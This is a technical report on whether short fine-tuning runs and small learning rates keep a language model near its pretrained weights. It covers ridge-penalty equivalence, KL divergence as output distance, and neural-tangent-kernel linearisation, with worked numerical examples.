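# Early stopping and small learning rates as implicit limits on distance from pretrained weights

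## Weights, outputs and the two meanings of staying close

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained. For large language models, a long first stage called pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. A much shorter stage then trains the same network to follow instructions, answer medical questions or refuse certain requests. What the network computes depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, and fine-tuning starts from the values set by earlier training. This report calls these starting values the *pretrained weights*, $\theta_0$, even if the model has already been trained to follow instructions.

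Developers usually want fine-tuning to teach the intended change and leave the rest of the model as it was, but the rest often changes too. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning cut general-capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. One model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% on mathematical correctness but failed to follow the formatting instructions in the questions. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, point out that such losses can extend to safety and alignment behaviour. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests could therefore become less likely to refuse them after being fine-tuned on accounting.

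Testing answers this only for the prompts that somebody thought to test. A general reason to expect that a short, gentle run cannot change much would therefore be worth a great deal, and theory seems to supply one: such a run keeps the weights near $\theta_0$. But "staying close" has two meanings here, close in weights and close in behaviour, and the comfort comes from sliding from the first to the second. (Closeness is also only closeness to the original. If the original model had bad habits, staying near it preserves those too.)

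### How a run moves the weights

Training needs a loss, a number that says how badly the model does on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent moves a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

Each such update is a step, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales its size. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. With 10,000 examples in batches of 100, an epoch takes 100 steps. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, say fine-tuning usually lasts two to five epochs because longer runs bring diminishing returns and may overfit. Early stopping means ending the run before the training loss reaches its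 minimum.

Learning rate multiplied by number of steps gives the *training time*. Three epochs of the example above at $\eta = 10^{-5}$ make a training time of 0.003. The quantity is useful because it limits how far plain gradient descent can go. The *displacement* $\delta$, the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, is the sum of all the steps, so if no gradient along the way is longer than $G$, then after $T$ steps

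$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \eta\,T\,G.$$

A low learning rate does not necessarily mean a short run if length is measured by training time, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, favour rates around $10^{-6}$ and observe that many studies reporting large losses of general capability used $5\times10^{-6}$ or $2\times10^{-5}$. But a thousand steps at $10^{-6}$ and fifty at $2\times10^{-5}$ have the same training time. When Marek and colleagues trained small models to a fixed loss at ever lower rates, the number of steps grew in inverse proportion, so training time stayed constant. Someone who lowers the rate and then trains until the task works may therefore not reduce training time at all.

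Language models are also seldom trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's magnitude, so each step changes the weight by roughly $\eta$ even where the gradient is tiny (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*). The inequality above does not apply to Adam as it stands.

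Three kinds of training come up repeatedly. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on fixed example responses by raising the probability of each next token in them. The responses come from outside the model, so they may be ones it would almost never produce.

*On-policy training*, mainly reinforcement learning, updates a model using responses it has just generated. A reward function scores the responses, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. Training therefore mostly changes the probability of outputs to which the model already gave some probability.

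*LoRA* keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains an addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an addition of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which the weights can move but does not by itself limit how far they move.

### Three distances

The most direct way to compare a fine-tuned model with the original is by *weight distance*, the size of $\delta$. It is measured here in the L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) unless another is named. Researchers often divide it by the size of $\theta_0$ to make models of different scales comparable.

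Weight distance can be computed without prompts, so it takes little compute, but it doesn't measure how much the model's outputs change. For example, if a model with two weights computes $f(x) = abx$, moving $(a,b)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(10,\,0.1)$ covers a distance of about 9 but leaves the function unchanged. Moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,\,1.1)$ covers a distance of only 0.14 and increases every output by 21%.

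A model's *internal representations*, the vectors that each layer computes as text passes through, lie between its weights and its outputs. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) measures how much they change by running the pretrained and fine-tuned models on the same inputs, finding the main directions along which each model's vectors vary, and averaging the angles between the two sets of directions. Identical models give an angle of zero. A larger angle means that the fine-tuned model organises its inputs differently, but the difference may not be noticeable in the text it produces.

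*Output distance* compares the probabilities that the two models assign to possible text on a stated set of prompts. The choice of prompts matters as much as the formula. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as a change in outputs on prior data, the kind of text the model had already learned. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measures output change on prompts from the new task. The same two models can be far apart on one of these sets and nearly identical on the other.

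An experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that a model's outputs, internal representations and weights can change at different times within a single run. They pretrained an eight-layer transformer on passages in English and in French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped generating French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French lasted longer. The vectors for coherent French sentences remained distinct from those for the same sentences with the tokens shuffled, and this distinction began to fade only after about 100 steps. When the researchers put French back into training before that point, the model recovered it immediately. After that point, relearning was much weaker. The weights kept drifting long after the outputs had settled.

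### KL divergence on three tokens

The usual measure of output distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the usual sense because swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value.

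In a toy example, a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and receives one prompt. Fine-tuning makes the model more decisive by lowering the probability of "unsure" from 10% to 0.1% and raising the probability of "yes" by the same 9.9 percentage points.

| Token | Original | Fine-tuned | Term in KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) | Term in KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.600 | 0.699 | −0.092 | 0.107 |
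| no | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| unsure | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.461 | −0.005 |
| Sum | | | **0.369** | **0.102** |

The column that puts the original model first is *forward KL*, which weights each token by how often the original model produced it, so the near-disappearance of "unsure" dominates the sum. *Reverse KL* weights each token by the fine-tuned model's own probabilities, so a token it hardly ever produces contributes almost nothing. In the limit, where "unsure" is exactly zero and "yes" is 0.7, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is 0.108.

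If the example is reversed, so that the original model gives "unsure" a probability of 0.1% and the fine-tuned model gives it 10%, the two totals swap and forward KL is only 0.102. Forward KL, the direction favoured in research on forgetting, is therefore larger for a lost habit than for a newly gained one of the same size. That suits the study of forgetting, but it works less well for studying unwanted new behaviour, where the worry is a response that used to be very rare.

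### Outputs and observed behaviour

Output distance is still different from behaviour in the everyday sense of what a test reports. Both models in the table give "yes" as their most likely token, so a test that records only that token finds no difference between them. The same test can also record a changed answer when the output distance is very small. If two answers have probabilities of 51% and 49% and fine-tuning reverses them, the KL is only 0.0008 nats in either direction.

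Response length and averaging over prompts add to the gap. KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average of only 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token answer. Averaging over prompts can hide a change that is confined to a few of them. A change of 0.369 nats on one prompt in a thousand, with none elsewhere, averages less than 0.0004 nats, so a small average does not rule out a much larger change on a dangerous prompt.

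### The chain of inference

The argument from a short run to an unchanged model can now be written out:

few small steps → small displacement → nearly linear change → small output change → similar behaviour.

Each arrow is a separate claim, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the next.

For plain gradient descent, calculating displacement from training time is almost simple arithmetic, but we still need to know how large $G$ is and decide what counts as a small displacement. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) criticises earlier work for simply hypothesising that the fine-tuned model stays near the pretrained one, and concedes that the distance can be substantial. It uses an explicit penalty to keep the two models close.

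"Nearly linear" refers to the first-order approximation

$$f_{\theta_0+\delta}(x) \approx f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\delta,$$

where $f$ is the model's output on input $x$. For a smooth function this holds once $\delta$ is small enough, and how small that is depends on how fast the gradient itself changes around $\theta_0$. The approximation can fail while the outputs barely move. It can also hold while they move a lot, which is the more troublesome case for the chain. If the gradient has length 1,000, a displacement of length 0.01 in its direction shifts the output by 10. Where the output is a token's log-odds, that multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Linearity makes a change predictable, and predictable changes can be enormous.

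The last arrow, from output change to behaviour, is subject to all the problems described in the previous subsection, namely near-ties, long answers and rare prompts. This arrow matters most to a developer, but theorems about weights don't cover it.

### Four views

Four bodies of work bear on the chain, and each has serious arguments behind it. The first treats early stopping as roughly equivalent to training to the end with a *ridge penalty* on the squared distance from the starting weights. The classical setting is linear regression, the subject of *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018). *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) examines whether similar connections hold beyond linear regression. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends the equivalence to a sequence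 of regression tasks, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. This is the closest of the three settings to fine-tuning. Sun and Raskutti extend early-stopping theory to pretrained transformers, under assumptions that include very wide networks.

A second group holds that fine-tuning is often nearly linear. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) describes it this way only if the first-order approximation holds and the gradients stay about the same as before training. The paper finds that both conditions are often met when a prompt turns the new task into filling in a blank, which its models had learned to do in pretraining. It does not claim this for fine-tuning in general. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also belong to this group.

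Lin et al. and Rofin et al. argue from experiments that small learning rates help protect a model's existing abilities. They compare how much of those abilities remains when performance on the new task is roughly equal. Neither group claims that a small rate guarantees protection. Lin et al. report cases in which it does not remove the damage, and Rofin et al. consider it almost impossible in practice for a model to learn to follow instructions without losing some general skill.

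Shenfeld and colleagues think weight distance is the wrong measure to watch. In their experiments, forgetting follows output change, measured by forward KL on the new task, and only loosely follows the size of the weight change. Marek and colleagues also focus on outputs, adding a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on earlier text in place. They also find that low learning rates reduce forgetting, so the output-change and ridge views overlap. The two views differ mainly over what a developer should constrain, because the ridge penalty penalizes movement equally in every direction in weight space, including directions that leave the model's outputs unchanged.

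## The case that a short training run acts as a ridge penalty

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace early stopping to a 1974 paper on inverse problems in applied mathematics and to 1989 experiments with neural networks. Statisticians already had another way to keep an estimate from moving too far, ridge regression. Its penalty normally pulls the weights towards zero, but here it pulls them towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$. For linear regression, a little algebra shows how closely the two methods agree.

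### Least squares from pretrained weights

Take a linear model with feature matrix $X$, targets $y$ and $n$ training examples. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2n}\|y - X\theta\|_2^2,$$

and its Hessian, $H = X^\top X/n$, is the same at every $\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ be the minimiser closest to $\theta_0$. (With more weights than examples there are infinitely many minimisers.) Then

$$L(\theta) = L(\theta^*) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*).$$

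The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in weight space. Along each one, the loss is a parabola whose curvature $s$ is the matching eigenvalue. This curvature equals the average squared change in the model's predictions on the fine-tuning examples when the weights move one unit in that direction. The predictions therefore change most along the steepest directions, and they don't change at all where $s = 0$.

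Because the directions don't interact, it is enough to follow one of them. Let $g$ be the gap between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^*$ along it, and $d(t)$ the distance covered by training time $t$. Gradient flow obeys

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}t} = s\,(g - d), \qquad d(0)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d(t) = \left(1 - e^{-st}\right) g.$$

Now train to the end with a penalty on distance from $\theta_0$ instead. Along the same direction this means minimising $\tfrac12 s(d-g)^2 + \tfrac12\lambda d^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

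$$d = \frac{s}{s+\lambda}\, g.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1/t$ turns the second fraction into $st/(1+st)$, so both fractions depend only on $st$. Both are close to $st$ when $st$ is small and approach 1 as it grows. The table gives the share of the gap that each method closes for $t = \lambda = 1$.

| Curvature $s$ | Gradient flow | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 91% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

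In the flat direction the two methods are indistinguishable, and both leave the pretrained value almost untouched. A short fine-tuning run therefore does little to the parts of the model that the new data barely constrain. In the steep direction, ridge leaves 9% of the gap open and gradient flow leaves 0.005%, about 2,000 times less. A ridge penalty keeps pulling towards $\theta_0$ however strongly the data pull the other way, while a run of fixed length almost fully converges in the steep directions and stays there.

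Gradient flow also moves at least as far as ridge in every direction, since $1-e^{-x} \ge x/(1+x)$ for every $x \ge 0$. Ali and colleagues found numerically that the ratio of these two fractions peaks at 1.2985, so the total displacement of a stopped run is between 1 and 1.3 times that of the matching ridge solution.

That displacement grows steadily with $t$, because every factor $1-e^{-st}$ does. If the gap is 1 in each of the three directions in the table, the displacement is 0.64 at $t = 0.1$, 1.18 at $t = 1$, 1.42 at $t = 10$ and 1.55 at $t = 100$, approaching a limit of 1.73. The weights move mostly in the steep direction at first and almost entirely in the flat one later. Training ten times longer to remove the last bit of training loss therefore mostly changes weights that the fine-tuning data hardly determine.

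### The penalty that matches exactly

No single value of $\lambda$ makes the two fractions equal for all curvatures at once. An exact match needs a penalty whose strength varies by direction, and solving for it gives

$$\lambda_s = \frac{s}{e^{st}-1}.$$

At $t = 1$ this strength is 0.995 for $s = 0.01$, 0.58 for $s = 1$ and 0.0005 for $s = 10$. Stopping early is therefore exactly equivalent to a quadratic penalty on distance from the start, with strength close to $1/t$ in the flat directions and near zero in the steep ones.

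Ali and colleagues prove this for a start at zero. The result carries over to any start, because subtracting $X\theta_0$ from the targets turns a run from $\theta_0$ into a run from zero whose weights are the displacement $\delta$. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) state the shifted version directly in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, crediting it to a 1996 paper by Santos. They study meta-learning, which trains a starting point from which a few gradient steps suffice for each new task. They show that $k$ steps of gradient descent on a linear model give the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior that is centered on the starting point and is narrower for smaller $k$.

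The prior's shape depends on the curvature of the *new* task's loss and on the optimiser (Adam's rescaling of the steps would change it), but not on the data used to train the original model. A short run therefore barely limits movement away from the pretrained weights in directions where the fine-tuning loss curves sharply, even if old abilities also depend on those directions.

### The 1.69 bound

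The best-known theorem in this area is by Ali and colleagues, who prove that at every training time $t$ the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.6862 times the risk of ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$. The risk of an estimate is its expected squared distance from the true coefficients. They assume that the targets are a linear function of the features plus noise, where the noise has mean zero, constant variance and no correlation between examples. They assume nothing about the features.

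The proof splits the risk along each direction into the squared share of the true signal that the method has not yet learned and the variance from fitting noise. Gradient flow leaves less of the signal unlearned than ridge does, so the first part of its risk is never larger. It moves up to 1.2985 times as far as ridge, so its variance is at most $1.2985^2 \approx 1.69$ times as large. Adding up the directions gives the theorem.

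The same bound holds for predictions on the training inputs. For predictions on new inputs, they could prove it only on average over true signals with no preferred direction. After the shift to $\theta_0$, this assumes that the change the new task requires is equally likely to point in any direction. I don't expect this to hold in fine-tuning, because pretraining has presumably fitted some directions much better than others.

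In simulations, the risks of gradient flow and ridge were much closer than the theorem guarantees. With 500 examples, 1,000 Gaussian features and the best tuning for each method, gradient flow's risk was 0.4% higher than ridge's. When the researchers paired solutions of equal length instead of setting $\lambda = 1/t$, the risks differed by at most 0.5% along the whole path.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound on new inputs to signals pointing in any direction. The proof requires somewhat better-behaved features and a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio, and the constant may be larger than 1.69. The paper also shows that early-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, but ridge can fall further and further behind as the data grow, even with the best possible $\lambda$.

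The 91% in the table is the reason. If most of the signal lies in steep directions, ridge either leaves part of it unlearned or needs a $\lambda$ so low that it fits noise elsewhere. In one of their families of problems, ridge's worst-case risk shrinks no faster than $n^{-0.8}$, while that of a well-stopped run shrinks like $n^{-0.89}$. At a million examples, these rates differ by a factor of about 3.4, ignoring constants. This favors early stopping and counts against treating the two as the same method.

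A bound on risk would not make the two estimates the same. They could have identical risk while lying on opposite sides of the truth, each at distance 1 from it and 2 from each other. The truth in these theorems is also the truth about the new task, so risk measures how well the fine-tuned model has learned that task, not how far it has moved from the original. The 1.69 bound therefore adds nothing to what the formulas for $d$ show about that distance.

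### When stopping early helps, and when a penalty makes it redundant

Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, drop the idealisation of infinitely small steps and allow any starting point. Let $\tau^2$ be the noise variance and $\sigma^2$ the average squared difference, per weight, between the start and the true coefficients. Averaged over such differences, the best share of the gap to leave open along a direction of curvature $s$ is

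$$\frac{\mu^*}{s+\mu^*}, \qquad \mu^* = \frac{\tau^2}{n\sigma^2}.$$

Ridge with $\lambda = \mu^*$ matches this exactly, so a well-chosen penalty is right for every direction at once. A stopped run can't do this, because the best stopping time, $t = \ln(1+s/\mu^*)/s$, differs by direction. For $\mu^* = 1$ it is 0.24 at $s = 10$, 0.69 at $s = 1$ and 0.995 at $s = 0.01$. Any single stopping time is therefore a compromise, but the penalty for it is small. Under the same kind of averaging, Ali and colleagues show that it adds at most 21% to the error.

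The formula also implies that, in fine-tuning, the best stopping point comes earlier when the pretrained weights are closer to what the task needs, because $\sigma^2$ is then smaller and $\mu^*$ is larger.

Whether early stopping helps depends on the learning-rate schedule. With a constant rate, or one that decays like $1/k$ at step $k$, training eventually minimizes the training loss and fits the noise, so stopping at some earlier point is always better. If the rate decays faster, say exponentially, the steps can become too small for training to get that far. The schedule then already limits training as early stopping would, and stopping even sooner may only hurt.

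An explicit ridge penalty can also make early stopping redundant. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that once the penalty's strength reaches $\mu^*$, further training never raises the average risk. They illustrate this with 40 examples and 100 features, where $\mu^*$ is about 0.31. With penalties of 0 and 0.06, the risk fell and then rose, so stopping early helped. With penalties of 0.31 and 0.49, it kept falling. For the weaker penalties, the risk at the best stopping point was similar to the risk after training to the end with a penalty of 0.31. Both methods limit distance from $\theta_0$, so a developer who already penalises that distance strongly enough gains nothing on the new task by also stopping early.

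### Where the learning rate comes in

Real training takes finite steps. One step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining gap along a direction by $1-\eta s$, so after $k$ steps the run has closed

$$1 - (1-\eta s)^k$$

of it. The remaining gap shrinks only if $1-\eta s$ lies between $-1$ and 1, which means $\eta < 2/s$. The steepest direction sets the limit for the whole run. At $s = 10$ the limit is $\eta = 0.2$. With $\eta = 0.19$ the weights overshoot the minimum at every step but settle down. With $\eta = 0.21$ each overshoot is 10% larger than the one before, and after ten steps the weights are 2.6 times as far from the minimum as when they started.

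When the learning rate is well below the limit, $(1-\eta s)^k$ is close to $e^{-\eta k s}$, so only the product of the learning rate and the number of steps matters. With $s = 1$ and a training time $\eta k$ of 1, two steps at $\eta = 0.5$ close 75% of the gap, ten steps at 0.1 close 65%, and a hundred at 0.01 close 63.4%, compared with 63.2% for gradient flow. When the learning rate follows a schedule, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces the product. Sonthalia and colleagues tested six schedules on features from two standard image datasets, with artificial targets. The summed rate largely determined how the risk behaved, even for a schedule that drew every learning rate at random.

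In this theory, a small learning rate does not by itself protect pretrained abilities, because halving the rate and doubling the number of steps gives almost the same model. If lower rates preserve abilities even when the product of rate and steps is held fixed, as some experiments suggest, the cause must be something that least squares leaves out.

The run in the earlier example, 300 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, has a training time of $t = 0.003$, so $\lambda = 1/t$ gives a penalty of strength 333. How much this penalty limits movement in a direction depends only on how it compares with the curvature $s$. A direction with $s = 1{,}000$ closes 95% of its gap in this run, and plain gradient descent at this learning rate is stable for curvatures up to 200,000. A short run can therefore be practically complete in many steep directions.

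### Other convex losses

Language models don't train on squared error. For other losses, the curvature changes with the weights, so training no longer separates neatly into independent directions.

Suggala, Prasad and Ravikumar (2018), in *Connecting Optimization and Regularization Paths*, study losses whose curvature stays between two positive numbers, $m$ and $M$, in every direction and at every point. They bound the distance between the gradient-flow solution and a matching ridge solution at each moment of training. The bound is zero when $m = M$, so the two paths coincide, and it loosens as $m$ and $M$ move apart. In large networks, where many directions are almost flat, $m$ would be close to zero and the bound would be weak.

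They also show that the paths can part if flat directions exist. Their counterexample is the function

$$f(x,y) = \frac{(x+1)^2}{y+100},$$

which is convex for $y > -100$ and reaches its minimum at every point with $x = -1$. As the ridge penalty goes to zero, its solution approaches the minimiser closest to the start. Gradient flow also drifts in the $y$ direction on its way, since a larger $y$ lowers the loss until $x$ arrives at $-1$, and so it ends somewhere else. The difference is tiny, however. From a start at $x = 2$ the weights travel a distance of about 3, and solving the equations puts the two end points only 0.02 apart.

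How bad can it get? *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* answers this for every convex loss with a finite maximum curvature $\beta$, provided $\eta \le 1/\beta$. Write the loss as a function of displacement, let $\delta$ be the displacement of gradient descent at training time $t$, and let $u$ be that of ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$. A standard property of gradient descent gives

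$$L(\delta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-u\|^2 \;\le\; L(u) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2,$$

and because $u$ minimises the penalised loss,

$$L(u) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|u\|^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-u\|^2 \;\le\; L(\delta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|^2.$$

Adding the two gives $\|\delta-u\| \le \|\delta\|/\sqrt2$. The angle between the two displacements is therefore at most 45 degrees, and $\|\delta\|$ is between 0.585 and 3.415 times $\|u\|$.

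The ridge comparison is very general but rather loose. The stopped run has moved about as far as the ridge solution, in broadly the same direction, but the difference between them can be 71% as large as the whole displacement. The analogy therefore describes how far the weights move much better than where they end up.

### Data with no finite minimum

Logistic regression predicts probabilities for two classes, and next-token training uses the many-class version of its loss. Data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. Scaling up those weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without limit, but only logarithmically with training time. Data are usually separable when the model has more weights than there are examples.

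In overparameterized logistic regression, the weights move ever farther from their starting values, without limit, unless training is stopped or a penalty is added. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* studies this problem with Gaussian features and noisy labels generated by a logistic model. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the model's probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, but if it continues forever, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity and the probabilities stay wrong. For a broad class of these problems, any model that fits all the training labels also needs exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible error rate, while a stopped run needs only polynomially many. The good stopping time in these proofs depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorems show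 that a good stopping time exists but don't provide a rule for finding it.

The link with ridge still holds on separable data, at least in direction. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that, for linear predictors with any convex, strictly decreasing loss, if either the gradient-descent path or the ridge path settles on a direction, the other settles on the same one. For the logistic loss, this direction separates the classes by the widest margin. The distance between the two paths shrinks to zero under a common condition on the examples nearest the boundary, but on one dataset of two points it grows without limit. The proven growth is slow, like the logarithm of the logarithm of the weights' length, which is about 2.6 for a length of a million.

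### What is left for non-convex networks

The theorems above do not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. Suggala and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, and Sonthalia and colleagues leave non-linear models. *On the connections between algorithmic regularization and penalization for convex losses* (2019) extends the equivalence to convex losses in general and lists non-convex losses among the open questions.

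One useful piece does carry over. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, whatever the shape of the loss. Combining this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{t\,\bigl(L(\theta_0)-L(\theta_t)\bigr)}.$$

The displacement can't exceed the square root of training time multiplied by the drop in loss. For a training time of 0.003 and a drop of 1 nat, that is 0.055. Unlike the inequality in the previous section, this one doesn't require a bound on the gradient. A ridge penalty of strength $1/t$ limits its solution to the same distance, apart from a factor of $\sqrt2$, because moving further would increase the penalty by more than it reduces the loss. So a short run of plain gradient descent with small steps stays near its starting point, even in a network.

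The detailed picture from least squares does not carry over to networks. In least squares, each direction has a fixed curvature and a fixed starting gap to the minimum, and movement slows as that gap closes. In a network, the steep directions can rotate as the weights move, and some curvatures are negative. Along a direction with curvature $-\rho$ and a starting slope of size $a$, gradient flow moves a distance of $a(e^{\rho t}-1)/\rho$, which speeds up with time, while ridge with $\lambda = 1/t$ moves $at/(1-\rho t)$. At $\rho t = 0.1$ the two distances differ by less than 6%. At $\rho t = 0.9$ ridge has moved about six times as far, and at $\rho t = 1$ the penalised loss no longer has a minimum along that direction. The correspondence is therefore good for runs that are short compared with $1/\rho$, but $\rho$ is not a setting that can be chosen.

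For non-linear models, Grant and colleagues still describe the stopped weights as a peak of an implicit posterior distribution, though not necessarily the highest one. Without a formula for the prior, this description is more useful for describing the result than for predicting it.

The full least-squares account applies only if the network's outputs change almost linearly with the weights over the whole run. With squared error, the network then behaves like a linear model whose features are its own gradients at $\theta_0$, and one could compute the curvatures in the table before training starts.

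## The case that fine-tuning is nearly linear around the pretrained weights

A model that is nearly linear in its weights can still be a very complicated function of its input text. The first-order expansion, $f_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\delta$, is linear in the displacement $\delta$ but not in the input $x$.

The two-weight model from the first section, $f(x) = abx$, shows when the linear expansion is accurate. At $(1,1)$ the gradient with respect to the weights is $(x, x)$, so the expansion predicts an output of $(1+\delta_a+\delta_b)\,x$. If the weights move to $(1.1,\,1.1)$, it predicts $1.2x$, and the true output is $1.21x$. If they move to $(10,\,0.1)$, it predicts $9.1x$, but the true output is still $x$. The error is exactly $\delta_a\delta_b x$, so halving both changes cuts it to a quarter.

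### From a network to kernel regression

Take one gradient step on a single training example $x'$ with target $y'$ and half the squared error as the loss. The weights move by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla f(x')$. According to the expansion, the output on any other input $x$ then changes by

$$-\eta\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x').$$

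$K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK. It is large when the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, and zero when their gradients are perpendicular. (A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so each entry of the kernel is really a whole matrix, with a row and a column for every token. A single output is enough to show the idea.)

With $n$ training examples, let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are their gradients at $\theta_0$. The loss of the linearised model is

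$$\frac{1}{2n}\bigl\|(y - f_{\theta_0}) - \Phi\,\delta\bigr\|_2^2.$$

This is the least-squares problem of the previous section, with gradients in place of features and the original model's errors in place of targets. The same solution therefore applies. The kernel matrix of the training examples is $K = \Phi\Phi^\top$, and the nonzero curvatures $s$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. If $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between a new input and the training examples, and $K$ is invertible, gradient flow gives

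$$f_t(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}\bigl(I - e^{-Kt/n}\bigr)(y - f_{\theta_0}),$$

while training to the end with a ridge penalty gives

$$f_\lambda(x) = f_{\theta_0}(x) + k(x)^\top (K + n\lambda I)^{-1}(y - f_{\theta_0}).$$

Both are forms of kernel regression. The weights no longer appear, and the change in the model's output on a new input is a weighted sum of that input's kernel values with the training examples. The ridge comparison with $\lambda = 1/t$ still holds in each direction.

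Suppose two training prompts each have a kernel value of 2 with themselves and 1 with each other, and both outputs start 1 below their targets. This pattern of errors has a curvature of 1.5, so gradient flow closes 78% of the gap by $t=1$, and ridge with $\lambda=1$ closes 60%. If one output starts 1 too low and the other 1 too high, the curvature is only 0.5, and gradient flow closes 39% by $t=1$. Gradient flow therefore corrects the outputs faster when they need to move in the same direction than when they need to move in opposite directions. In the first case, it also moves the output for a third prompt by 0.26 by $t=1$, if that prompt was not in the training set but has a kernel value of 0.5 with each training prompt.

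All of this assumes the gradients stay as they were at $\theta_0$. If they rotate during training, the features in $\Phi$ change, and so does the kernel.

### Why the scale of the output matters

Any smooth model follows its linearised version at the start of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, reserve the term *lazy training* for the less expected case in which the two stay together until training stops. For squared loss, they derive a sufficient condition by comparing how much one gradient step changes the loss with how much it changes the model's gradient:

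$$\kappa = \|f_{\theta_0}-y\|\;\frac{\|\nabla^2 f_{\theta_0}\|}{\|\nabla f_{\theta_0}\|^2} \ll 1.$$

The condition holds if the outputs start close enough to their targets, or if the model is steep enough compared with its curvature.

Chizat and colleagues argue that the underlying cause of laziness is the scale of the output, although earlier theory had linked it to width because very wide networks with standard random starting weights become lazy. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies both the steepness and the curvature by $\alpha$, but $\kappa$ divides the curvature by the square of the steepness. If the distance to the targets stays bounded, $\kappa$ therefore falls like $1/\alpha$, whatever the width.

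A variant of the two-weight model with output $\alpha(ab-1)$ illustrates this. Training starts at $(1,1)$, where the output is 0, and raises the output to a target of 2. With $\alpha=1$, both weights end at 1.73, a displacement of 1.04, compared with 1.41 in the linearised model. With $\alpha=100$, both weights end at about 1.01, a displacement of 0.0141, which agrees with the linearised model to within 0.5%.

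Width helps only if the scaling is right. For a two-layer network that multiplies the sum of its $m$ hidden units by $\alpha(m)$, the expected $\kappa$ is at most of order

$$m^{-1/2} + \frac{1}{m\,\alpha(m)}.$$

With $\alpha(m) = 1/\sqrt m$ and 10,000 units, this is 0.02, ignoring constants. With $\alpha(m) = 1/m$, the second term stays at 1 at any width, and training can remain nonlinear even at infinite width.

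Short training also helps keep fine-tuning nearly linear. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearised version by a constant times the square of the training time. They point out that such a bound is informative for large or ill-conditioned problems, where training usually stops long before it converges. Early stopping therefore supports the ridge view both by limiting the displacement and by helping keep the model in the regime where the least-squares formulas apply.

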